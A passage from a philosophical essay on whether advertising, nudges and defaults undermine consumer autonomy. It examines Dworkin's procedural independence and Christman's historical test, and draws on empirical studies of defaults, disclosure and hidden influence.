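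Dworkin's formula mentions influences that subvert reflection and influences that improve it, but Ben's campaign may do neither. His acceptance meets the condition if only influences that subvert reflection are excluded, but fails if only those that improve it are allowed. The stricter reading would also exclude most of the tastes that people pick up from their friends. Vice favours the lenient reading, on which the condition rules out influences such as force, deception and brainwashing but doesn't require every desire to have a special origin.

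We also can't sort the cases just by whether the influence is a course or an advertisement. Suppose Burgundy growers sponsor the course, and the teacher sneers at anyone who prefers Rioja until the students stop trusting their own palates. The students will learn more words for describing wine but become less able to disagree. But an advertisement explaining how wines from different Burgundy villages differ might lead Ben to compare them at a wine shop.

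A blind tasting could help show what the campaign did to Ben. If he prefers the cheaper wine and buys it from then on, he can still revise his desire. If he prefers it but insists that his palate must be at fault, the campaign may have weakened his ability to learn from what he tastes. Even then, the explanation may be innocent, because he may knowingly care more about the occasion than the flavour. In that case he is like the woman who feels daring in Pongo Peach.

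### Circularity

If "subverting" reflection just means making it non-autonomous, then the condition means only that acceptance is autonomous unless something has made it non-autonomous, which is true but doesn't help us judge Ben's case. The word "alien" has the same problem, because an alien acceptance is presumably one that isn't the person's own.

Dworkin's *Epilogue* to the 1988 book gives a better definition, which roughly distinguishes influences that interfere with the rationality of higher-order reflection, such as hypnotic suggestion and deception, from those that don't, such as true information and rational inquiry. The definition isn't circular, because we can often tell that someone's reasoning has become worse before deciding whether she is autonomous. For example, a customer who believes a false claim about aspirin has worse grounds for approving of her preference than she had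 before.

However, the definition brings back the disagreement about what counts as responding well to reasons. Judged by Ben's own values and the facts, his reflection has gone wrong if he believes that serving Burgundy will win him promotion, but not if he merely enjoys the thought of those kitchens. Dworkin's examples lie at the two ends of a range, and the campaign falls in the middle because image advertising is not hypnosis, deception or true information.

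Dworkin also proposed a practical sign. When a person has been hypnotized or deceived, "we think of someone else as responsible for his reasoning and his conclusions". That fits Gretel, whose psychologist is plainly responsible for her conclusions. It helps less with Ben, because asking who is responsible mostly restates the disagreement about him. People who think he governs his own choices will hold him responsible for his conclusions, and those who think the campaign governs him will blame the advertisers.

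A more promising way to avoid the circularity is to describe the capacity by what a person can do. We can ask whether Ben knows of other wines he might like, whether he notices when a Burgundy disappoints him, and whether he drinks less of it once he has found something better for the money. A psychologist could ask people such questions before and after a campaign without using the word "autonomy". Someone would still have to decide how large a loss counts as subversion, and whether it matters that Ben has lost a little judgement about wine but none about anything else.

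### Regress

Christman attributes another objection to Irving Thalberg. If a desire is autonomous only when the person accepts it, and the acceptance must be autonomous too, then it seems that she must also accept her acceptance. Write A₁ for "her first-order desire is autonomous", A₂ for the same claim about her second-order desire, and so on. Then

A₁ requires A₂, A₂ requires A₃, A₃ requires A₄, …

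and nobody can complete the series. Stopping it causes a different problem, which Christman calls the *ab initio* problem. Whatever desire is at the top has no further acceptance behind it, so all the desires below it seem to get their autonomy from something that has none.

Frankfurt thought that a person could end the series by making a decisive commitment. Gary Watson called such a stopping point arbitrary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt answered that a commitment is decisive when the person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to keep deliberating, and that stopping then is not arbitrary. This is reasonable up to a point, since a shopper who has counted her change twice and got the same answer has a reason not to count it again.

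It doesn't help with manipulation, though. Christman points out that a hypnotist could include an instruction to go on identifying with the desire even after learning about the hypnosis. The victim would then have no reservations, but her lack of doubt would be a result of the interference. If Ben is equally wholehearted about Burgundy, that could be because he has thought it through or because nothing in a year of advertisements gave him reason to question it.

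A better way for Dworkin to stop the regress is to treat procedural independence as a requirement on how the second-order acceptance came about, not as a further acceptance. A₁ then requires that the person accept her desire and that nothing have subverted her reflection, so no third level is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most replies to the regress add a requirement of this sort. Thalberg's charge that procedural independence itself starts the regress holds only if "independent" means "autonomously accepted". Dworkin must explain subversion without mentioning autonomy to escape either the regress or the circle, and if he can, he escapes both.

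Marilyn Friedman doubted that higher-order desires deserve so much authority. In her example, as Christman tells it, a woman's upbringing has convinced her that housework is her duty. She hates washing the dishes but makes herself do it. Her dislike may reveal more about who she is than her principles do. An advertiser could put Ben in a similar position by persuading him that he ought to like Burgundy, so that he drinks it out of duty while wishing for a beer. A theory that always gives priority to the higher-order desire would then favor the desire the advertiser instilled over Ben's own taste. Friedman proposed that a person's desires should fit together across the levels, with neither level always taking priority.

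### Judgement learned from other people

Everyone's ability to reflect comes partly from other people. Parents and teachers give children a language for thinking about their wants, and most of their early ideas about what is worth wanting. Vice therefore calls it "absurdly strong" to require that a person be the only cause of their own motives, and quotes Joel Feinberg's remark that each newer self is the product of outside influences and of an earlier, less fully formed self. Vice also quotes Stanley Benn, who held that an autonomous person needs reasons and the ability to reconsider when new reasons appear, but not "a capacity for conjuring criteria out of nowhere".

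If that is right, we should ask what Anna and Ben can do with the standards that others gave them. Anna learned from her teacher to look for balance in a wine. She can use that idea to criticize a bad Burgundy, or even the teacher's favourite. Ben can't use his standard, that accomplished people drink Burgundy, to criticize any Burgundy, however bad. But he also has other standards, such as whether he enjoys the wine.

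Vice also argues that a bad origin need not disqualify a desire permanently. Many people first asked for a breakfast cereal because of a cartoon character on the box. If one of them compares it with other cereals at thirty and still likes it best, she has done what Dworkin described in 1976, and it would be odd to insist that the cartoon still influences her.

This reply is less convincing when the influence is large. Vice borrows Alfred Mele's case of a person whose beliefs and values someone else has imposed. She may well approve of them after critical reflection, because she can judge them only by those same values. To recover, she needs some beliefs or values that the influence didn't reach. Ben has plenty, since his opinions about money, friends and beer have nothing to do with the campaign. It is less clear that a person has enough of them if the influence covers her whole idea of a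 good life.

### Consumerism as a way of life

Some critics think that advertising as a whole has that much influence. According to Aylsworth, Lippke (1989) argued that advertisers try to induce an "uncritical acceptance of the consumer lifestyle as a whole", as well as particular desires. Someone who wants a new kitchen may approve of the desire on reflection because she believes that such purchases make people happy, but advertisers have encouraged that belief too. Her approval then lacks procedural independence, and Arrington can't use it to show that the desire is hers. Lippke also made the political objection that advertising makes people unresponsive to criticism of the institutions they live under and lets corporations' economic interests dominate their lives.

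If Lippke is right, Hayek's reassurance that rival advertisers pull people in different directions is only partly true. The growers of Burgundy and Rioja compete for Ben's business, but both encourage him to think that a good day should end with something he has bought. Estimates of how much one brand gains from its advertising can't measure an effect that all brands' advertising has in common.

They can't confirm it either, and Phillips's objection that critics blame advertising for the effects of capitalism has some force here. Even without advertisements, people who work for wages and see what their neighbours own might learn to want new kitchens. Critics also risk treating contentment as proof of the damage. Lippke is right that approval doesn't prove independence, but it doesn't prove dependence either, so a critic needs some way to recognize a contented consumer who has thought about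 it.

Sneddon (2001), whose argument Aylsworth also sets out, indicates what to test for. He distinguished the "shallow autonomy" of particular choices from the "deep autonomy" of a person's capacity for self-rule. Deep autonomy depends on what the philosopher Charles Taylor calls strong evaluation, in which people reassess their desires and their whole conception of the good life. To do this well, Sneddon argued, a person must be open to other ways of living and have a language rich enough to describe them. He believed that advertising damages both, leaving people unable to see beyond consumerism.

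One of Vice's examples, Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, helps show what deep autonomy adds. Stevens thinks constantly about what makes a great butler but, until very late, hardly at all about whether to devote his life to being one. Vice argues that he meets Dworkin's conditions and still fails to govern his life. Similarly, a man may compare forty cars carefully and never consider working fewer hours and taking the bus. He may make an excellent choice of car, and perhaps no single seller has affected his judgement.

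Cunningham replied that Sneddon's standard is far too strict because it limits autonomy to the few people who actively reflect on life's deepest questions. Adherents of almost any ideology would also fail to meet it. A Catholic who has accepted her faith, for example, "has little reason to search for beliefs and values outside it". Cunningham added that capitalism may also be an authentic part of someone's identity.

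Aylsworth suspects that this reply attacks a straw man. Autonomy comes in degrees, so Sneddon can say that advertising leaves people less autonomous without saying they have none. He may also require only the capacity for strong evaluation, which a Catholic can have without regularly questioning doctrines such as the Trinity. Finally, belonging to a faith doesn't itself make her less autonomous, since what matters is whether she came to it autonomously.

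These are good answers, and the Catholic could probably pass. She may have friends who believe nothing of the kind, and she has words from her religion, such as "vocation" and "temptation", in which to question how she lives. But the answers also narrow the charge against advertising. If the capacity is enough, most contented consumers may have it too, since they have read novels, know a few people who live on very little, and could say what is attractive about living that way. The remaining claim is that advertising somewhat weakens this capacity. That may be true, but showing it would take evidence comparing what people can imagine and describe with and without heavy advertising.

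Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, explains that a theory of autonomy can demand too much, denying authority to people whose decisions deserve respect, or too little, giving authority to harmful decisions that don't deserve it. Pugh is writing about patients, but shoppers are in a similar position. If the man with the forty cars lacked basic autonomy, officials would have less reason to leave his spending to him, and critics of corporate power don't want that. It makes more sense to treat deep autonomy as an ideal that he falls short of.

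### Must the person also be free of others' control?

Dworkin put no limits on what an autonomous person may choose. He wrote, in a sentence Vice quotes, that such a person "can be a tyrant or a slave, a saint or sinner". Some critics think no purely procedural test could be enough. Their usual example is a woman who was raised to see a subservient life as her calling and who sincerely approves of it. These critics also require substantive independence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as freedom from external constraint, especially by other people, in forming one's desires and plans. It names Natalie Stoljar, Paul Benson and Marina Oshana as defenders of this requirement.

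A shopper can give up substantive independence on purpose. Suppose Anna, tired of choosing, signs a five-year contract with a club that decides every month what wine she will drink. She has read the terms and likes the idea. The arrangement is autonomous by Dworkin's standard but not by a strict standard of substantive independence, because somebody else now makes the decisions. Applying the strict standard to wine seems fussy, but it would seem less so if she let the club decide where she lived and whom she saw.

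Dworkin refused to go further because, if doing as others direct were always incompatible with autonomy, then loyalty, commitment and love would be too. A related objection in the Stanford entry is that a substantive test reserves the word "autonomous" for ways of life that a particular political outlook approves of. Defenders of substantive tests reply that a procedural test can't explain why people value autonomy, and that a weakly substantive one may rest on values that all reasonable people could accept. Another objection, in the entry's notes, is that a test designed to protect oppressed people may imply that they have a lower moral status than their oppressors, who pass it easily.

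Knutzen distinguishes two kinds of view that are both often called "substantive". The first places direct constraints on choices, ruling out some of them, such as a subservient life. The second places indirect constraints, which allow any choice but require something of the person who makes it. Benson now holds that this person must have a sense of her own worth. Knutzen classes Stoljar among those who require her to be able to recognize and respond to the norms that apply to her choices. Knutzen finds direct constraints unconvincing but sees considerable merit in indirect ones.

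Indirect constraints are the more useful kind for judging advertising. Suppose a cosmetics firm runs a campaign suggesting that a woman with grey hair has let herself go. A customer who comes to believe this may reason without error that she should dye her hair, and may approve of wanting to. She has heard no false statement about the dye, so a procedural test may find nothing wrong. Under Benson's requirement, we can object that the campaign worked by lowering her opinion of herself and perhaps her trust in her own judgement.

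Knutzen also objects that purely formal views like Dworkin's treat facts and values differently for no good reason. Everyone would agree that the firm had interfered with her reflection if it lied about what the dye contains. But a formal view gives no grounds for objecting if the firm taught her a mistaken idea of what makes a person worth respecting, though this may distort her reflection far more. The danger is that critics will call any value they dislike mistaken. The idea that grey hair is shameful is easy to call mistaken, but no one can show that it is a mistake to think Burgundy is elegant.

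### How far the condition gets

Procedural independence implies that there is a line between ordinary and autonomy-diminishing influence, but it doesn't specify where, and it settles only the extreme cases. Dworkin more or less acknowledged this in the *Epilogue*, where he described a better understanding of the difference between independent and dependent evaluations as perhaps the most crucial conceptual problem he had left unsolved. Fourteen years later, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) still called the distinction "extremely elusive" and added that philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy but disagree about why.

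The condition does not support the claim that non-reflective selling always diminishes autonomy. Chocolate at the till can tempt a woman without making her worse at deciding whether she approves of the temptation. In cases of image advertising like Ben's, someone still has to decide how much influence over his standards is too much. Christman later suggested asking Ben himself whether he would have resisted the way he came to want Burgundy if he had paid attention to it.

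## Testing whether the consumer would accept how the desire was produced

Under the test Christman (1991) proposes in *Autonomy and Personal History*, whether Ben's desire for Burgundy is autonomous depends on his own judgment of how it was produced. Suppose someone explains the Burgundy campaign to him, including why the agency chose those kitchens and those successful days. If he would have resisted had he known this at the time, his desire isn't autonomous. If he would have let the campaign influence him anyway, the desire may be his own, even though he never thought about it.

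On this historical account, autonomy depends on how a desire arose as well as on what the person thinks of it now. Christman thinks present attitudes aren't enough because conditioning can make a person's desires fit together perfectly, as Gretel's case illustrates.

### Christman's three conditions

On this account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she didn't resist the way the desire was developing when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention;
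2. nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance;
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Condition 1 covers both consumers who notice how a desire is being produced and those who hardly notice. Anna knew that her wine course was changing her tastes and carried on with it. Ben hardly noticed how the advertisements were affecting him, so whether he meets the condition depends on what he would have done if he had noticed. Most non-reflective selling resembles Ben's case, so the test usually has to rely on a hypothetical.

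Condition 2 guards against manufactured consent, such as that of a victim whose hypnotist has told her to go on identifying with the desire.

Condition 3 is easy to meet. Christman asks only that a person's beliefs contain no obvious contradictions and that her preferences not be circular, as they would be if she preferred Burgundy to Rioja, Rioja to beer and beer to Burgundy. He rejects a standard based on objectively good reasons because, under that standard, her autonomy would have little to do with what she actually thinks and decides.

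Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, points out that condition 3 requires rationality only in reflection on how the desire developed. Suppose a woman knowingly took up online poker at thirty, noticed her enthusiasm growing and did nothing to stop it. At thirty-five she gambles away her rent while judging that she shouldn't. Her desire seems to pass all three conditions, yet she hardly governs her spending. Christman told Mele privately that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present too. That may not resolve the problem, because she sees her situation clearly and still can't stop. We therefore have to ask whether she accepts the desire now, as well as how it developed.

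Christman came to regret focusing so narrowly on desires, as he says in his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993). This matters for defaults, because a traveller who overlooks a pre-ticked box buys insurance without coming to want it. To apply the test to him, we have to ask whether he would have resisted the way the purchase came about.

### Maya, Ricardo and Samantha

Aylsworth uses Christman's conditions to separate cases that other critics of advertising treat alike. Maya, whose unconscious fears a social media site exploits, can give reasons for everything she buys. But Aylsworth argues that she would have resisted if she had seen the site choosing news stories that kept her afraid.

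In Aylsworth's case about news reading, Ricardo tells a site in a questionnaire that above all he wants to see a wide range of viewpoints, but he reads only a few partisan outlets. The site knows that he has a strong unconscious desire for sex appeal, so it shows him advertisements that subtly suggest well-read people are more attractive. He starts reading more widely and says he enjoys the articles. Crisp and Noggle would have to object to this as much as to Maya's treatment, because both sites work through motives that their users can't examine. On Christman's account, Ricardo might not have resisted this influence, since the site was helping him do what he had said he wanted.

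Aylsworth claims only that Ricardo might not object to how his desire was produced. Ricardo could instead find it repugnant that anyone had played on his sexual insecurity, whatever the purpose, and his new reading habit would then fail the test.

Samantha has tried everything to stop smoking and asks a hypnotist for help. If the hypnotist succeeds by using an unconscious fear, it seems implausible that he has undermined her autonomy. She is arguably more autonomous without a craving she never wanted.

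Aylsworth then changes the story so that Samantha merely tells a social media site that she would like to quit. The site infers that she cares about her social status and shows her advertisements linking smoking with low status, until she buys nicotine patches and quits. Aylsworth treats the two versions much alike, but Samantha asked for hypnosis in the first, whereas in the second she, like Ricardo, stated a goal without mentioning methods. If she later learned that the advertisements had taught her to look down on smokers, including her own mother, she might be glad to have quit and still wish the site had not used that method.

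Christman's test can give different verdicts on the same psychological mechanism because it concerns the person's attitude to the mechanism. People usually care about both the outcome of an influence and how it produces that outcome, and accepting the outcome doesn't imply accepting the method.

A more ordinary example is an exercise or language app that reminds users how many days in a row they have practised. Aylsworth knows that such reminders work by non-rational means and would consent to them anyway. If nothing is wrong with how that consent arose, this is a counterexample to step 3 of the argument for "always", because a non-reflective influence changes what the person does without making it less self-governed. Aylsworth cautions that someone who accepts the reminders should also ask why she wants to exercise. If she has absorbed an unrealistic idea of how her body should look, the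 app may be helping her pursue a desire whose origin she would reject.

### Why Aylsworth still condemns most manipulative advertising

This account permits some manipulation, but Aylsworth thinks it condemns the vast majority of current manipulative advertising. People don't usually want others to plant desires in them for profit. Ricardo's site served his own aim, but a drinks company makes its cola a symbol of youthful exuberance for the company's benefit.

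This is a prediction about what consumers would say, and Aylsworth offers no survey to support it. Hyman, Kostyk and Trafimow (2023), in *True Consumer Autonomy*, agree that consumers tend to reject such shaping of their desires when they attribute it to corporate profit instead of concern for society. But they also report the opposite view, that someone who pays for *Vogue* or *GQ* is choosing to let its image advertisements influence her. It is at least plausible that such a reader knows roughly what the advertisers are doing and is happy to keep reading.

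The profit motive alone also cannot explain which influences people would resist. A baker may open his shop door so that the smell of bread reaches the street, and many passers-by would know he does it for money and not mind. The same people would probably mind if they learned that a bank had designed its website to make them forget they were overdrawn. Both businesses want to profit, but the bank profits from its customers' mistakes. Aylsworth's condemnation is convincing for advertising like that directed at Maya. Whether it is convincing for a cheerful drinks advertisement depends on how much viewers care where their cheerfulness came from, which probably varies.

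### Establishing a refusal that never happened

Since Ben didn't attend to the campaign, someone has to work out how he would have responded if he had. His response may depend on the description he hears. A shopper may not mind learning that "the shop puts chocolate where people queue", but she may be indignant if she learns that "the shop puts chocolate where tired people have to stand next to it, because they give in more often". Both descriptions could be true of the same display, and Christman's conditions don't specify how much detail she has to attend to.

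The consumer's answer can also depend on when someone asks her. On the morning she starts a diet, she might object to the display tempting her, but at six in the evening she might be grateful for it. Choosing the morning answer because she was calmer assumes that her calmer self has more authority, even though the choice seems reasonable.

Behaviour provides some evidence of whether consumers accept an influence. A customer who avoids the tills with sweets, or who asks a company to stop sending her offers, has resisted it. But most people do nothing like this, and their inaction could mean that they accept the influence, have never noticed it, or find it too much trouble to avoid.

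Under this test, influences that seem harmless can also violate autonomy. Suppose a man dislikes salespeople on commission so much that he would refuse on principle to listen to one. An assistant whose commission he doesn't know about shows him accurate running costs for two kettles, and he comes to want the one that is cheaper to run. He would have walked away if he had known about the commission, so by condition 1 his desire for the kettle isn't autonomous, even though he formed it by weighing good evidence himself. Condition 3 doesn't exclude his refusal, because he may be unusually touchy without holding any obviously contradictory beliefs. A defender could reply that the man objects to the assistant's motives and not to how his desire developed, but then Aylsworth can't use consumers' dislike of the profit motive to condemn advertising either.

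### People who would accept anything

It does not trouble Christman that some people want to be influenced in unusual ways. For any process said to subvert autonomy, he replies, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants to make her choices that way. If a rich woman tells her favourite shop to tempt her by any method it likes, because she enjoys being surprised by what she brings home, her purchases express a decision about how to live. It would be strange to protect her from the shop's methods in the name of autonomy.

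Her case differs from that of someone whose tolerance the influence itself produced. The hypnotist's victim would pass the philosopher Robert Young's simpler test, which is whether a person still identifies with a desire after learning where it came from. Condition 2 is supposed to exclude the victim, but applying it requires knowing which factors inhibit self-reflection. This is easy to tell for a hypnotist's instruction but much harder for Ben's image advertising. Dworkin's condition has the same difficulty.

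### Children

Aylsworth thinks young children probably can't reflect with even minimal rationality on desires that advertising gives them, and so doesn't extend the account to them. A six-year-old who wants a cereal because of the cartoon tiger on the box can't meet condition 3, but neither can one who wants it because she tried it at a friend's house, and few people think the friend's parents interfered with her autonomy.

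If the consumer is a child, her parents could say whether they would accept the process on her behalf, but this protects their authority more than her autonomy. We could instead ask what she is likely to say about it as an adult. This fits a historical account of autonomy better, but her adult opinion will partly depend on the upbringing that the advertising was part of.

### Satisfaction with the purchase

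Hyman and colleagues explain that some psychologists judge autonomy by whether consumers endorse their choices afterwards. By then, consumers also know how the purchase turned out. Suppose a salesman uses the same flattery to sell the same sofa to two couples. One couple love the sofa and remember him as charming, while the other get backache from it and remember him as slippery. If only the second couple say they would have resisted, the difference may mostly reflect how each couple feel about the sofa, since he influenced both in the same way.

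Self-deception can have the same effect before any fault appears, because it is unpleasant for buyers to admit that flattery made them spend £2,000. Condition 3 excludes self-deception but provides no way to detect it. A researcher could ask buyers about the sales pitch before the sofa arrives, or compare satisfied and dissatisfied buyers who heard the same pitch. If buyers' acceptance of the pitch depends on how comfortable they find the sofa, it is poor evidence about the pitch itself.

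Christman later developed his account in terms of "non-alienation", which Quante (2012) examines in *Autonomous by default*. Roughly, a person must not feel alienated from a desire when she reflects on how she came to have it. This test does not rely on an imaginary act of resistance in the past, but a couple who love their sofa are unlikely to feel alienated from having wanted it.

### Surveys of what people accept

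In *Do People Like Nudges?*, Sunstein reports a nationally representative American survey that found widespread support, across party lines, for the kinds of nudges that democratic governments have adopted or seriously considered. He grants that people's views can't resolve the ethical questions. Those views also can't establish whether a particular person's choice was autonomous.

Suppose a shop pre-selects next-day delivery for 100 customers, and this changes the choices of 20. Afterwards, 75 of the 100 say they accept the pre-selection and 25 object. The 20 whose choices changed could all be among the 75 or all among the 25, so 75 per cent approval does not show whether any of them accept it. Approval would have to exceed 80 per cent to guarantee that at least one of them did.

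*The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2018) reports online experiments in three countries. Most participants accepted gentle government interventions, but a substantial proportion would have preferred the government simply to provide information. Some even refused to make the choice the government was promoting, although they would otherwise have made it. Their refusal therefore seems to be an objection to the process, which is what Christman's test concerns, rather than to the outcome. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, and people may be less willing to refuse when it means actually giving up something they want.

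Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, compared open and covert nudges among 2,775 people in the United States and Canada. Each person read about one programme meant to help with eating, purchasing, exercise, investing or productivity at work. In the eating scenario, the open nudge displayed the nutritional content of food in a company cafeteria, while the covert nudge moved unhealthy food to less convenient places. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how the programme would affect their choice between two employers, or two credit card companies in the purchasing scenario.

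People favoured the open version more in every scenario except productivity, but the differences were modest. For eating, the open programme averaged 6.81 and the covert one 6.33. Both averages are above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that many people would accept even the covert version if it helped them eat better. People who thought a programme worked more through conscious thought also expected their decisions under it to be more authentic.

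Those comparisons left out anyone who disagreed with the description. Half of the people who had read that an influence was subconscious rated it as mainly conscious, and 17 per cent of those who had read that it was conscious rated it as mainly subconscious. When Felsen and colleagues included everybody, the preference for openness disappeared for eating but remained for purchasing, exercise and investing. Applying Christman's test by survey is therefore risky, because people may judge a process they find more believable than the one they read about.

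### Who is doing the influencing

People also care who is influencing them. *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy* (Niker, Reiner and Felsen, 2018) examines "pre-authorized" influencers, people or institutions to whom someone has given preferential access to her decisions, often because they share her outlook. American participants each imagined one situation. In the voting scenario (403 people), a man talked them out of voting for the mayor, with or without giving reasons. He was either a close friend who shared their worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview they didn't know. In the eating scenario (428 people), a phone app recommended by a local health centre improved their diet, either by texting them reasons or by flashing subliminal pictures of healthy food. Participants imagined either that they used the centre regularly and trusted its mission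 or that they had never used it.

Participants rated how objectionable, manipulative and welcome the influence was, from 1 to 100. Doubling the study's regression weights, which compare conditions coded −1 and 1, gives these approximate differences in points:

| Comparison | Objectionable | Manipulative | Welcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting: reasons instead of none | −30 | −18 | +26 |
| Voting: like-minded friend instead of acquaintance | −14 | −15 | +16 |
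| Eating: texted reasons instead of subliminal pictures | −14 | −22 | +8 |
| Eating: trusted centre instead of unfamiliar one | −22 | −18 | +28 |

In the eating scenario, participants found subliminal pictures from the trusted centre somewhat less objectionable and more welcome than reasons from the unfamiliar one. This counts against the view that consumers always reject hidden influence. But participants who read the version with the trusted centre also had to imagine that they were "health nuts", so they may have welcomed the pictures because they wanted to eat well, as Ricardo wanted to read widely, rather than because they trusted the centre.

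A follow-up with 382 people tested the effects of familiarity and a shared worldview separately in the voting scenario. A shared worldview made the influence about 15 points less objectionable, and familiarity made it about 8 points less objectionable. Neither the friend nor the health centre was selling anything, so we can't infer from these results how readily people would accept influence from a favourite brand.

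In a later chapter, *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, Niker, Felsen and colleagues suggest that pre-authorization loosens a "skeptical filter" through which people pass information. This saves effort when the source deserves trust, but leaves them exposed when it doesn't. Pre-authorization also tends to develop gradually, as friendship does, without anyone deciding on it. A customer may therefore give an app a lot of influence over what she buys and realize it only when someone asks her. Niker and colleagues accept that an influence can be welcome without being proper, and treat people's welcome only as a proxy.

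### Expecting an influence and living through it

All these surveys asked people to imagine an influence. According to *The effect of nudges on autonomy*, laypeople expect nudges to harm their autonomy, but this may not match what they feel when making a real choice. In *Experiencing default nudges*, Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström (2024) gave 2,083 people differently designed choices across three experiments. More people chose an option that benefited others when it was the default, but they didn't report less autonomy or less satisfaction with their choice.

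That is evidence against the idea that defaults generally make people feel controlled. It is weaker evidence that the defaults preserved people's autonomy, because Maya would probably also report feeling autonomous.

### Telling people about the default

Disclosure experiments come closer to Christman's test, since researchers draw people's attention to an influence and then observe what those people do. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked American volunteers to fill in a hypothetical form about their end-of-life medical care. The paper gives the number of participants as both 758 and 1,027. For each of five treatments, such as dialysis, either the option to prolong life or the option to put comfort first was already ticked. The researchers told some people about the defaults beforehand and others only after they had finished. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing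 ticked.

| Share choosing comfort, averaged over five treatments | Comfort default | Prolong-life default | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, before learning of the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Second form, by those who learned only after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

Among people who learned of the default afterwards and chose again with nothing ticked, about two thirds of the original gap between the groups remained. The gap narrowed mostly because people with the prolong-life default moved 6 points towards comfort. The defaults had no clear effect on people's overall goals for their care, which most already felt strongly about.

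Some people who kept their answers may have accepted the default's influence, but keeping an answer does not show this. The researchers had told everyone that other participants received the opposite default, so participants had no reason to defer to their own default as a recommendation. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the first form may have changed how people thought about the treatments. If so, a participant could sincerely examine her answer, find reasons for it and keep it, without being able to tell whether she would have had those reasons if the other box had been ticked. Even if she wanted to resist the influence, she might not know which of her thoughts to distrust.

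Experiments with consumers support the same conclusion. In *Ethically deployed defaults*, Steffel, Williams and Pogacar found in seven experiments that disclosure changed how fair people thought a default was but didn't weaken its effect. They attribute this to consumers not knowing how to counter the way a default biases their judgement. In an article for The Conversation, *Default choices have big impact*, they add that openness had benefits even when the default served the interests of whoever had set it. Consumers may therefore think better of a seller who admits to steering them for profit, which we wouldn't expect from Aylsworth's prediction. But they could find a practice fairer without accepting it.

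Disclosure sometimes gives people a new reason to keep the default. In *Consumer Choice of Default Options*, a study of investment decisions, people who received a disclosure were more inclined to think that the person who designed the choice endorsed the default. An investor who keeps the default for that reason has taken the disclosure as advice, and may never have considered whether she minds how defaults work.

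*Ethically Deployed Defaults* also reports that defaults had a weaker effect when people had to state their preferences for the default and its alternative. This suggests that at least some consumers who keep a default after a warning do so because it still directs their attention, rather than because they have considered its influence and decided to allow it.

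## Testing whether the consumer could notice and resist

Some people who keep a default after a warning may have tried to set its influence aside and failed. Asking whether they accept the influence doesn't reveal this. Other tests are therefore based on the customer's control over the choice, meaning whether she could have noticed what the seller was doing and could easily have acted differently. These tests are easier to apply than Christman's, because nobody has to guess what she would have thought of a process she never considered.

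### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their two conditions for it. The person isn't consciously aware of the influence, and it works "in a way they couldn't easily become aware of". The second condition excludes a good deal of ordinary selling. A customer who passes a pyramid of biscuits while thinking about a job interview doesn't notice it, but she would if she looked up. An online shop that chooses which reviews to show a customer based on her browsing is a better example of hidden influence. She can read every review on the page, but she can't tell from the page that other people see different ones.

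The definition fits what seems to bother people about defaults. *And How Would That Make You Feel?* (Wachner, Adriaanse and de Ridder) found that people expected a default to reduce their autonomy but didn't expect this of nudges that appeal to social norms. The expected reduction was smaller when participants weren't told that most people are unaware of such influences.

But the definition leaves out open pressure, such as the nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions. Suppose a man tries to leave a gym, and the manager phones him every evening for two weeks to ask what his children will think of a father who gives up. He knows what the manager is doing. If he renews his membership to stop the calls, he probably had less control over that decision than a customer who picks up biscuits without noticing the pyramid.

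Radim Belohrad suggests that the hidden part is the influencer's intention. Someone who notices an influence but misunderstands its purpose may never consider whether to resist it. His account covers a salesman who pretends to be making friends, but not the gym manager, whose purpose and method are both obvious. A defender of the definition could call the manager's phone calls pressure and keep "manipulation" for hidden influences. Manipulation would then be only one way a customer can lose control.

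### Open policies and open instances

A seller can be open about a policy without being open about each use of it. Luc Bovens drew this distinction in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), one of the first philosophical discussions of nudging. For example, a cinema could announce on its website that it flashes brand names during films. The policy would be public, but viewers couldn't tell when a name appeared. Bovens thought that openness about the policy wasn't enough, and that a watchful person should be able to detect each instance.

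A supermarket may never have published a policy on placing sweets beside the till, but anyone who thinks about it can work out why they are there. Few people shop that watchfully, though. A father hunting for his bank card while his daughter climbs out of the trolley could in principle detect the display's purpose, but it is unclear how much that possibility helps him.

### Resisting without noticing

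Yashar Saghai made ease of resistance part of the definition of a nudge. In the version Parmer quotes, a nudge works mainly by triggering "shallow cognitive processes", leaves the person's options in place and is "substantially noncontrolling", meaning she can easily resist it. According to Saghai, a person can easily resist only if she is able to notice the pressure and stop herself from going along with it, and her circumstances make neither difficult.

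Engelen and Nys adopt this condition and point out that an influence people can't easily resist is therefore not a nudge. Critics cite organ donation, where 5 to 30 per cent of people are registered if they have to opt in and 90 per cent or more if they have to opt out. Defenders can reply that such a powerful default is a "shove". But this reply makes nudges easy to resist by definition, so the definition doesn't show whether a customer can easily untick a particular box. Someone has to find that out before calling the box a nudge.

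Saghai's first ability implies that people can resist an influence only if they are able to notice it. Gabriel De Marco and Thomas Douglas argue against this in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*. Suppose a grocer puts his most profitable crisps by the entrance, expecting people to take the first acceptable packet they see. One fussy customer looks at every packet in the shop before choosing, and so resists the influence without suspecting that the layout had a purpose.

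Parmer describes two kinds of reason that could interrupt a rule such as "take the first option that is good enough". The customer may have a stronger reason to do something else, as the fussy customer does. Or she may decide the rule gives her no reason at all in this shop, perhaps because she suspects that someone arranged the shelves to keep her from a better option. Only the second depends on suspecting an influence. Parmer knew of no study that had directly tested whether either kind stops people from following the rule.

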